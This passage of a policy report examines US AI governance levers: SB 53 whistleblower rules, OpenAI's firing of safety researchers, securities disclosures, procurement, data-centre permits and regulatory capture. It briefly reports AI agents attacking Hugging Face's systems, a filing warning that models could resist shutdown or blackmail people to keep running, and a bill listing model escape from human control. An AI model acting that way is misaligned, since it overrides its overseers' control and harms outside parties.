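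Arms control between the United States and Russia is a closer parallel, because both sides had the weapons and each wanted proof that the other was keeping its promises. The New START treaty allowed each country up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. An agreement with China on AI inspections would be just as vulnerable if relations worsened. It would also require the US government to let foreign inspectors into American companies, so it could not replace federal action.

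## Employees, investors, public buyers and local permits

Employees, shareholders, government customers and local authorities can put pressure on a frontier developer even if there is no AI regulator or treaty. Employees usually know the most about what the company is doing, while the others have leverage because the company needs their money, contracts or permits.

### Whom SB 53's whistleblower clauses protect

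Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing, according to a letter that 20 House Democrats sent OpenAI on 29 October. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that executives had replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. They also complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

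California's SB 53 legally protects some employees who give such a warning. The strongest protection is for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under the text published by FindLaw, a developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and must report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

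Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking.

| Who makes the report | Suspected violation of SB 53 | Catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Protected | Protected |
| Other employee | Protected under the general law | Not protected by either law |
| Contractor or outside evaluator | Generally not protected | Not protected by either law |

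SB 53 does not make clear who counts as a covered employee. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that the term could include anyone who works on information security, or only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risk. The danger must also be very large. A danger expected to kill 49 people would fall below SB 53's threshold, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

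Late amendments narrowed the protections. In early drafts, any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer could qualify, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation. It also reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. The California Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Developers often hire contractors to test their models for weaknesses by attacking them, so the amendment excluded some of the people most likely to find a danger.

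An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can order a temporary remedy while the case continues, and must consider whether the developer's action would deter other employees from speaking up. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

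Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether employees can claim damages under California's AI whistleblower law. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says that covered employees can claim damages for any harm they suffer, while Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for providing no compensatory or punitive damages. The law's whistleblower section mentions injunctions and legal fees but not damages. It does preserve remedies under other laws, so an employee who reported a violation could probably seek damages under the general whistleblower law. Someone who reported a danger that broke no law would have a weaker claim. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of the annual revenue of a company at the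 $500 million threshold.

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give an employee who makes a report monthly updates on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, withholding each report from anyone accused in it. If the two OpenAI employees had used such a channel, the company's directors should have seen their warnings within three months.

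### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside review of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had worked on the investigation. OpenAI suspected that someone had leaked details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside reviewers. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI's security staff examined the researchers' phones and found that some had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear.

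OpenAI says it fired the three employees for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation. Greenblatt denies leaking any confidential information to reporters. Without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation, outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were retaliation.

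SB 53 would probably not protect the researchers' conversations with Greenblatt, because outside safety groups are not on its list of who may receive a protected report. Balesni has a better argument that it protects his internal warnings, in which he urged colleagues, a senior executive and a board member to support an industry agreement against AI designs that hide a model's reasoning from people. He would still have to show that he was revealing a specific and substantial danger, not just recommending a policy.

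The dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking up, whatever OpenAI's reasons were. Korbak said former colleagues had become afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI's response includes a memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The House Democrats asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the whistleblower reports it has reviewed, which should give the first official indication of how often employees use the law.

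### The July letter and public resignations

Employees can also put pressure on a company by speaking publicly. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

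OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and the number of signatures soon rose to 1,224, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of his co-founders. This support gave the letter more influence but makes it a poor example of employees forcing management to change its mind.

Resignations are harder for a company to adopt as its own message. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic left publicly in February. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that some researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. Soon afterwards, Amodei and Altman publicly backed pacing and promised to let evaluators embed in their companies. Coxon's warning probably made it harder for them to stay silent, but the Hugging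 Face findings and a letter from state lawmakers had already increased the pressure on them.

AI companies have commercial reasons to respond to criticism. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on careers and global risks, argues that they fear losing staff and struggling to hire if employees decide they work for the "bad guys". In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he also reports that, after online criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite part of a federal bill it had drafted. In 2024, after an outcry over its restrictive exit agreements, OpenAI released most former staff from promises not to criticize the company.

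But employees can also weaken oversight. When OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman in November 2023, nearly all the company's staff threatened to leave unless he returned. Investors pressed for his return too. The board reinstated him within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

### What a stock market listing requires

A company that sells shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that describes the material risks of the investment. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. After listing, the company must publish quarterly and annual reports and disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material.

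Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October. CBS News found that nearly a third of its 335 pages concern risks. Anthropic warned that its models could resist being shut down, or blackmail people to stay in operation, and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company acknowledges making judgement calls about whether a model is safe to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate.

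Investors can sue over a materially false or misleading registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care. For most later statements, investors have to prove intent or recklessness.

A company can also mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let a claim of this kind proceed against Google's parent, Alphabet, which had not told investors about a security flaw in its social network, Google+. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A developer therefore has good reason to mention past incidents when it warns that its agents could break into outside systems. Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents in its registration statement, according to Hindustan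 Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

Securities law, however, protects investors and not the public. A developer can comply by warning investors about a danger without doing anything to reduce it. In the opinion piece *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that Anthropic said little about the risks to everyone else and proposes a second prospectus to cover them.

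The rule on cybersecurity incidents has a similar limit. If OpenAI had been a listed company in July, the compromise of its Artifactory server might have fallen under the rule, which covers threats to a company's own systems and data. But OpenAI would have had to disclose the compromise only after deciding that it mattered to investors. Damage to Hugging Face's systems alone would not have triggered the rule.

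### What shareholders can do without control

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, but most frontier developers have given control to someone else. Mark Zuckerberg holds roughly 60% of the votes at Meta, so a proposal he opposes can get at most about 40%. OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the directors of its for-profit company. According to thezvi, Anthropic's founders have a special class of shares that will let them largely run the company after it goes public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect Anthropic's public mission, gains control only once enough founders leave. Until then, the founders and employees together can overrule it.

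Outside shareholders can propose resolutions, which are usually advisory, and can sell their shares. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, shareholders can also ask to inspect certain company records if they have credible grounds to suspect wrongdoing. These records could show whether directors received warnings about a dangerous test.

Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to make a good-faith effort to monitor a central risk. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, a Delaware judge let such a claim proceed in 2021. Insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case, and Boeing agreed to add a director with safety expertise. A similar claim against OpenAI's directors would be harder to win because the company has a Safety and Security Committee. Shareholders would need evidence that the committee did little actual monitoring or that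 directors knowingly ignored its warnings.

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profits against a stated public purpose. Once such a company is listed, Delaware law lets shareholders sue over that duty if together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. In a $1 trillion company, $2 million is 0.0002% of the shares, so a small group of investors could bring a case. Winning would be difficult, because courts give directors wide discretion in striking that balance.

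So far, investors have done more to make Anthropic describe its risks than to make it reduce them. They may also push it to move faster. According to thezvi, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to build better AI, and that it would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

### Safety terms in public contracts

Even without an AI statute, a state or city that buys AI can write safety terms into the contract. It could require test results, prompt notice of incidents or access for an auditor, and could stop paying or end the contract if the supplier broke those terms.

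When San José, California, buys an AI system, it asks the supplier to complete an AI FactSheet, which covers the system's purpose, training data, test results and known limitations. City staff review the answers before the city uses the system. San José also founded the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that shares the form and a standard supplier agreement. A small town can use these documents to ask suppliers detailed questions without hiring AI specialists.

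These terms have made suppliers disclose information about their products, but there is little sign that they have changed how a frontier developer tests unreleased models. One reason is that the contracts are small relative to developers' revenue. In 2025 California State University, which has more than 460,000 students, agreed to pay OpenAI about $17 million for 18 months of ChatGPT. That is roughly $11 million a year, or 0.03% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $40 billion. Losing one such customer would make little difference to the company, though many governments using the same terms would have more influence.

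The law also limits what a state can demand. Courts give states more freedom as buyers than as regulators, but in 1986 the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law. The Court saw the policy as a punishment for past conduct, not an ordinary purchasing decision. A city would have a strong legal position if it asked for test results on the chatbot it was buying. A state would run a greater legal risk if it refused all business with a developer because of an incident in an unrelated test, especially if Congress had passed its own rules for such incidents.

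Government buyers can also press for fewer restrictions. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its tools in certain offensive operations, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, according to a Politico report cited in Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. Anthropic now lists unfavourable treatment in government purchasing among the risks to its business.

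### Permits for data centres

Frontier developers need large data centres, which need land, electricity and often a lot of water. A city or county can refuse to rezone a site or attach conditions to its approval. A water utility can limit supply. Utilities, grid operators and state regulators decide when a new site can connect to the electricity grid and who pays for new power lines.

Local permitting has already changed companies' plans. In September 2025, Google withdrew a proposal for an Indianapolis data centre after strong local opposition. xAI had been running gas turbines without air permits at the Memphis data centre where it trained its Grok models. After residents and environmental groups objected, the company applied for a permit, and in July 2025 the county health department approved 15 turbines with limits on their pollution. Less than a week later, Grok published antisemitic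 posts. The department had no authority over how xAI tested the model.

The pause on data-centre approvals in Texas in August 2026 had the same limitation. Withholding approval can delay a new site and make it more expensive, but a developer can still train models in existing data centres or rent computers in another state. A 2025 Texas law also sets special requirements for connecting sites that draw at least 75 megawatts to the grid, and it lets the grid operator make newly connected ones cut their demand in an emergency. These rules protect the electricity supply but do not require a developer to monitor its agents or secure a sandbox.

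A local authority that tried to add AI safety conditions to a permit would face several obstacles. Planning law mainly covers a project's physical effects, such as noise, traffic and water use. In California, a late amendment to SB 53 also stops cities and counties from writing their own rules for frontier models. And the company applying for the permit may not be the one that trains the model. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceX and at least $110 billion with Amazon, according to Hindustan Times.

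According to Newsbeast, Anthropic warned investors that increasingly organised local opposition to data centres could make it harder for the company to get enough computing power. If enough places refused new sites, AI development might slow across the industry, but the shortage would affect careful developers as well as careless ones.

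## Industry influence and the question of regulatory capture

Frontier developers help shape the laws that apply to them. They advise legislators and hire lobbyists, and their executives and investors finance election campaigns. Some of this influence improves the law, because few outsiders know how the companies train and test models. But SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and California's auditing laws all lost strict provisions before taking final form. Critics often call this regulatory capture, meaning that the industry has shifted regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A weakened bill does not prove capture, since legislators also drop provisions to win votes or because they change their minds.

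### How to recognize capture

The economist George Stigler published the best-known theory of capture in 1971. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation for its own benefit, since a government can keep out new competitors or prop up prices. Each established company gains a lot from this, while each customer loses too little to fight it. Scholars now associate the idea of "regulatory capture" with Stigler, although his article never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

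Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people diagnose capture far too readily. They give the example of an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created a federal railroad commission. Olney expected the commission to come round to the railroads' view over time. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only what one interested lawyer predicted. Carpenter and Moss set a stricter test, under which anyone who alleges capture should show:

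- what the public interest is, in terms specific enough for others to prove wrong;
- that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- that the industry meant to bring about the change, and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Carpenter and Moss require proof of intent to establish regulatory capture, because a company might benefit from a rule by accident or from a rule that also serves everyone else. They accept that this requirement may miss some real cases.

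They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulation, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without cancelling them. A legislator who believed SB 53 was weakly captured would therefore have reason to amend it rather than repeal it.

The public interest is the hardest part to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests comparing what officials did with the purpose of the statute that Congress passed. That test works for an agency that neglects its duties but less well for the state AI laws, because the companies bargained over the statutes themselves. The benchmark for those laws has to be an earlier version of the bill or independent expert advice, and people can reasonably dispute either one.

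### What 17 interviews found

The most detailed study of influence over AI policy is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They asked which channels of industry influence mattered most.

| Channel | Interviews that named it | What companies do |
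|---|---:|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer officials towards certain problems and remedies |
| Advocacy | 13 | Meet officials privately, at dinners or at panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund researchers or supply the computing they need |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold facts about their models or select favourable ones |
| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' deference to engineers and well-known executives |
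| Media capture | 7 | Influence the press, which in turn influences officials |

Companies can influence the regulatory agenda without meeting legislators about a bill. Some interviewees worried that companies were setting the terms of regulation by publishing their own safety policies, such as the one Anthropic released in 2023. SB 53 later required large developers to publish and follow such policies. This fits the interviewees' concern, but legislators could instead have chosen the approach because no better standard was available.

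According to a former congressional staffer, companies also like to argue about technical details because they know far more about them than legislators do. The same details can make a law work better, so legislators without their own expert have trouble telling useful advice from self-serving advice.

Four of the experts considered donations and gifts important at the time. They disagreed about the revolving door, the movement of staff between government and industry. Two mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who helped found the AI developer Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have covered the company.

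Most interviewees did not think the industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They mainly feared that companies would bring about weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, which was Stigler's central concern.

The table counts the interviews in which each channel came up and doesn't measure how much any channel changed the law. Wei and colleagues showed the interviewees a list of channels before asking about them, which may have prompted some of the answers. They recruited interviewees partly through their own contacts and approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. An expert may know that a meeting took place but not whether it changed a vote. The interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, so even this small group did not agree on the public interest that capture is supposed to harm.

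*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) offers some support for the claim that industry gains influence through academia. It reports that a large majority of academic computer scientists have taken money from or worked for large technology companies. These ties give companies an opportunity to influence research, but do not prove that any researcher changed a conclusion. The paper also warns that industries facing regulation have often called for more evidence as a way to delay it. This warning is relevant to SB 53, which its supporters defend as a way to gather evidence. Whatever legislators intended, a disclosure law that produced little evidence would have much the same effect as delaying regulation.

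### Lobbying and election spending

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry employed 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying grew from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reports that the company enlarged its policy team in September 2026 as efforts to regulate AI intensified in both parties.

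Election spending is far larger, and most of it goes through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which wants a national framework in place of separate state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to its advocacy group, Public First Action, according to The Verge Today (2026).

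The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, the state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. He ran for Congress in Manhattan and lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher on 23 June. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that groups favouring AI safety spent $19 million to help Bores, and Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him. The $19 million was about two-thirds of what such groups had spent nationwide by then.

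Bores's defeat is weak evidence of what the $8 million achieved. Observers had expected Lasher to win. A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg also spent $10 million on him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Lasher promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) warned against treating the result as proof that the industry's money had worked, or that later candidates would avoid the subject.

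Other races were just as mixed.

| Candidate | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Valerie Foushee, Democrat, North Carolina | Over $1.6 million in support from a Public First PAC | Won her primary |
| Jared Moskowitz, Democrat, Florida | Over $300,000 in support from Leading the Future in the primaries | Won in November |
| Darline Graham, Republican senator, South Carolina | $4.8 million in support from Building the Future, a group closely linked to Leading the Future | Lost in November |
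| Laurie Buckhout, Republican, North Carolina | Over $500,000 in support from Leading the Future's network | Lost in November |
| Aaron Flint, Republican, Montana | Over $500,000 in support from the same network; over $1 million against him from Guardrails Alliance, which favours regulation | Lost in November |

Leading the Future spent most of its money on candidates who were already likely to win, and most of those it backed in close races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which relays reporting by WIRED. Its overall success rate is therefore very weak evidence of what its spending achieved. The Democratic wave in November would probably have defeated several of the Republicans it backed however much it spent.

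Individual donors gave more than the AI committees had spent by June. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen Horowitz's two founders contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife contributed $50 million. Not all of this money concerned AI. Brockman reportedly withdrew a further $25 million donation to Leading the Future's network in September.

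The spending may have been aimed partly at politicians who were not on the ballot. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the committees want to show other legislators what happens to those who lead a campaign for regulation, or what support they can expect. If the threat works, some bills will never be introduced, and election results cannot show how many. However, at least one candidate, Manny Rutinel, made his support for AI laws in Colorado's legislature central to his campaign for Congress and won.

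### The SB 1047 veto

SB 53 was Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate frontier AI in California. His first, SB 1047, reached Governor Newsom in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to include a way to shut them down, undergo yearly outside audits and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Wiener had softened the bill that August, partly at Anthropic's suggestion, by dropping a proposed state agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then gave the bill cautious support, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

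The industry's intent and actions are easy to document in this case. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that registered opposition to the bill. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

It is harder to show that the veto went against the public interest. It did if the public interest is judged by what the elected legislature passed, but the governor is elected too, and his stated reason does not depend on the industry's profits. He objected that SB 1047 singled out models by their size and cost, when a smaller model in a dangerous setting could do as much harm. He also signed several other AI bills that month, so he was not simply refusing to regulate the industry.

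The veto is good evidence of industry influence but only suggestive evidence of capture, because outsiders can't tell how far the lobbying moved Governor Newsom. He could have written the same veto message whether he gave in to pressure or already disliked the bill. The attack on Hugging Face has since strengthened Wiener's case that the veto was a mistake, but nobody had that evidence in 2024.

### How SB 53 lost its audits

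The 2025 report by Newsom's expert group is a better benchmark for SB 53 than Wiener's own wishes. One of its main recommendations was that outsiders check developers' safety practices. SB 53 included an audit requirement until amendments removed it in the last weeks of the session.

Other late changes favoured developers, including the tenfold cut in the maximum penalty. The July draft would have made companies report the theft of a model's weights if it could lead to a safety risk. On 5 September a small edit limited that duty to thefts that cause death or injury. Thomas Woodside, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that an earlier warning would be useful because someone who fully controls a stolen model can train away its safeguards. By the time anyone is hurt, the state may have lost its chance to act.

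At least one change in the same round of amendments made the bill stricter. It lowered the number of deaths or injuries needed to count as a catastrophe from 100 to 50, after Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had questioned the higher figure. The companies would have had little reason to accept this change if they had simply dictated the text.

The public record does not show who asked for each edit. The Assembly's appropriations committee decides in private which bills to let through and in what form. Wiener's spokesman said the changes came out of talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener met TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. When the San Francisco Public Press asked who was behind particular amendments, his office said it was "unable to answer these questions".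 The edit with the clearest origin is the removal of contractors from the whistleblower protections, which the Assembly's analysis attributed to opponents' concerns.

Ordinary compromise explains much of the rest. The final bill passed the Assembly by 57 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, so Wiener probably had votes to spare, but he also needed the signature of Governor Newsom, who had vetoed his last attempt. This doesn't rule out industry influence, because the companies' lobbying may have contributed to Newsom's caution.

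The evidence makes weak capture plausible for SB 53. The law fell short of a reasonable benchmark and the companies were involved in the talks, although the evidence doesn't show that they caused most of the changes. Strong capture is very unlikely, because the law created duties that no developer had before and left no developer less regulated.

### The RAISE Act between June and December

New York allows a clearer comparison, because the legislature passed a complete bill in June 2025, before Governor Hochul negotiated its amendments. The June version required companies to report any event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been hurt. Such events included a model acting without a user's request, escaping, or slipping out of human control. The bill also let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division read the parts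 of safety plans that companies had redacted, except where federal law protected them.

The amended act instead took its definition of an incident from SB 53. The July attack would have fitted the June wording much better, because that version did not require an injury. The state would still have had to show that the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

The industry was active while Hochul was deciding on the act. Leading the Future named Bores as its first target in November 2025, a month before she signed it. But Hochul had other reasons to weaken the act. President Trump issued his order against state AI laws that December, and a law that matched California's was easier to defend against the complaint that every state was making its own rules.

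Hochul also kept or added some provisions that the companies had little reason to want. The act still has a 72-hour deadline, and the amendments created an office that can write further rules and charge developers for its costs. It is therefore clearer that the act moved away from the June bill than why it did. New York's legislators seem to have compromised rather than given in, accepting weaker requirements in exchange for an office that could add to them later.

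### SB 813 and AB 1405

Opposition to the two auditing laws that Newsom signed in 2026 is more clearly documented than support for them. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to SB 813's expert commission, which might have set demanding standards. The final law then dropped the commission and gave AI companies' engineers a formal role in advising on the criteria for verifiers.

But the companies did not get everything they wanted. In 2025 an early draft of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims, but the enacted law does not. AB 1405 became law despite the trade groups' opposition. It lost its 12-month ban on auditors joining companies they had audited, but audit firms had at least as much reason as developers to want that change.

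A developer that supports voluntary verification may want a credible way to prove that it is careful, or it may hope to make legislators less likely to pass a compulsory scheme. Its position on compulsory audits would be better evidence of its motives. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that the law should require independent evaluation, which counts against the second explanation in its case, though the company still had a say in what the evaluation would involve.

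### OpenAI and "reverse federalism"

OpenAI's position has changed more visibly than any other developer's. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat any company that followed federal or international rules as complying with state law. By September 2026 it was asking California to strengthen SB 53. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, now calls regulating through the states "reverse federalism". In a post reported by Engadget, the company suggested that state laws were laying the foundation for a national standard that Congress had failed to provide.

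Meanwhile, Brockman was one of the main funders of a committee that wants federal law to override state law. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argues that these positions are consistent if the aim is to help write the rules wherever they are being written. The donations are Brockman's own and do not establish what OpenAI wants as a company, though that distinction may not reassure a state legislator deciding whether to oppose it.

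The change does not meet the strict test for capture, because OpenAI asked for a stricter law. A good explanation for the change is that OpenAI learned from events. It made the request less than two months after disclosing that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the request covers that kind of failure.

OpenAI could have made the same request out of self-interest. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to spend as much. OpenAI asked California to require monitoring, which it had improved after July. The company's response to Newsom's November proposals will be better evidence of its motives, because those proposals would limit its freedom to write its own standard.

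### Whether safety rules entrench large companies

Some critics of AI regulation have nearly the opposite worry, that large developers will welcome strict rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to follow them. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls this "raising their rivals' costs". It sees safety advocates as the companies' unwitting allies, because the advocates persuade lawmakers that controls are necessary and industry experts then shape the details. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that lawmakers in a hurry are especially exposed to industry influence, because the technology changes quickly and they depend on the dominant companies for expertise.

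Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains that a rule can protect the public and still favour large firms. Established drug companies, for example, can bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than a small innovator can. The financial reforms that followed the 2008 crisis were supposed to make banks safer, but their costs also drove many smaller banks out of business.

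The state frontier laws differ from those examples because their thresholds exempt most start-ups. The San Francisco Public Press counted only five Bay Area companies that SB 53 covers, with a combined market value of almost $5.7 trillion. The law puts most of its costs on these companies, so it does little to protect them from smaller competitors. One economist told Wei and colleagues that the argument about barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs."

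The companies' behaviour also suggests that SB 53 did not favour large developers. If it had, more of them would probably have supported it, but only Anthropic did so publicly before it passed. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, yet concedes that in recent decades technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. Moss and Carpenter similarly find that Stigler's account of established firms securing barriers to entry fits modern health and safety regulation poorly.

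The exemption for small companies is not a permanent solution. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will train models above a fixed threshold. A growing developer may also hesitate to pass $500 million in revenue if many new duties begin there. Both problems would get worse if California replaced disclosure with mandatory outside testing during training, which costs far more than publishing a plan. Legislators could raise the thresholds or phase in the duties, though each change would give companies another chance to lobby.

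Later support from large companies won't settle the question of capture either. Carpenter and Moss discuss a federal limit on cotton dust in factories. Large textile firms stopped trying to change the limit once they had met it, and the economist Kip Viscusi concluded that they now valued it as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support could explain why the rule lasted. The same caution applies to developers that opposed SB 53 and now accept it.

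### Fifty legislatures or one Congress

Companies that want weak rules might find it easier to influence Congress or the states. One argument for the states is arithmetical. Suppose an industry has an 80% chance of stopping a safety bill in any one state, and ten states consider such bills independently. Its chance of stopping all ten is:

0.8^10 ≈ 11%

The industry would need to win only once in Congress. If that win produced a federal law that displaced state rules, it would also undo the industry's defeats in the states.

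But the states do not act independently. The same trade groups lobby in many capitals, and legislators copy one another's bills. New York and Illinois both adopted California's narrow definition of an incident, so a concession that companies won in California in 2025 now limits what three states can learn. The White House can also pressure several states at once. In NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), Doug Fiefia said that a one-line memo had stopped his Utah bill. That would be industry capture only if companies were behind the memo, which nobody has shown. Republican legislators in Pennsylvania and Texas told NPR that states should keep passing laws anyway, which suggests that it would be difficult to stop all fifty.

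Individual state legislatures are also less able than Congress to resist industry influence. Utah's meets for 45 days a year, and the regular session in Texas lasts 140 days every two years. State legislators have far fewer staff than members of Congress and get less press coverage. An expert sent by a company to help draft a bill may be their only source of technical advice. Fiefia, a former Google employee, was a partial exception, and he used that experience to propose regulation.

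Congress can draw on more expertise but hears from few people. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, in which 21 people testified. The Senate's 60-vote threshold also helps anyone who wants no law, since 41 senators can block a bill.

California has a particular weakness, which is money. Personal income tax supplies about two-thirds of its General Fund, and the richest 1% of taxpayers usually pay 40% to 50% of that tax. Their income depends heavily on the stock market and on shares in technology companies. If Californian employees and investors made $100 billion in taxable gains from selling shares in AI companies, at the top state rate of 13.3% the state could collect up to:

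$100 billion × 13.3% = $13.3 billion

That is more than 5% of the General Fund. The Little Hoover Commission, a state watchdog, has also estimated that the AI industry could add more than $400 billion to California's economy by 2030. Even without lobbying, a governor facing a deficit has an obvious reason not to upset the companies.

Under Carpenter and Moss's test, this dependence is not capture unless the industry acts on it. A company could do so by threatening to leave. Moving its headquarters would not free it from SB 53, but California would lose tax revenue as employees moved away, so the threat could still work. The Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy* predicts a race to the bottom in which smaller states cut rules to attract investment. States are more likely to cut rules for data centres, which bring construction work and property tax to the place that hosts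 them, than safety rules that apply wherever a company sells its models.

Counting laws does not show which level of government better resists industry influence. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* cites a survey that found states enacted 276 AI laws from 2023 to 2025, only 33 of which regulate how private businesses develop or use AI. The low number might be the result of successful lobbying, or most legislators might have cared more about deepfakes and state agencies' use of AI.

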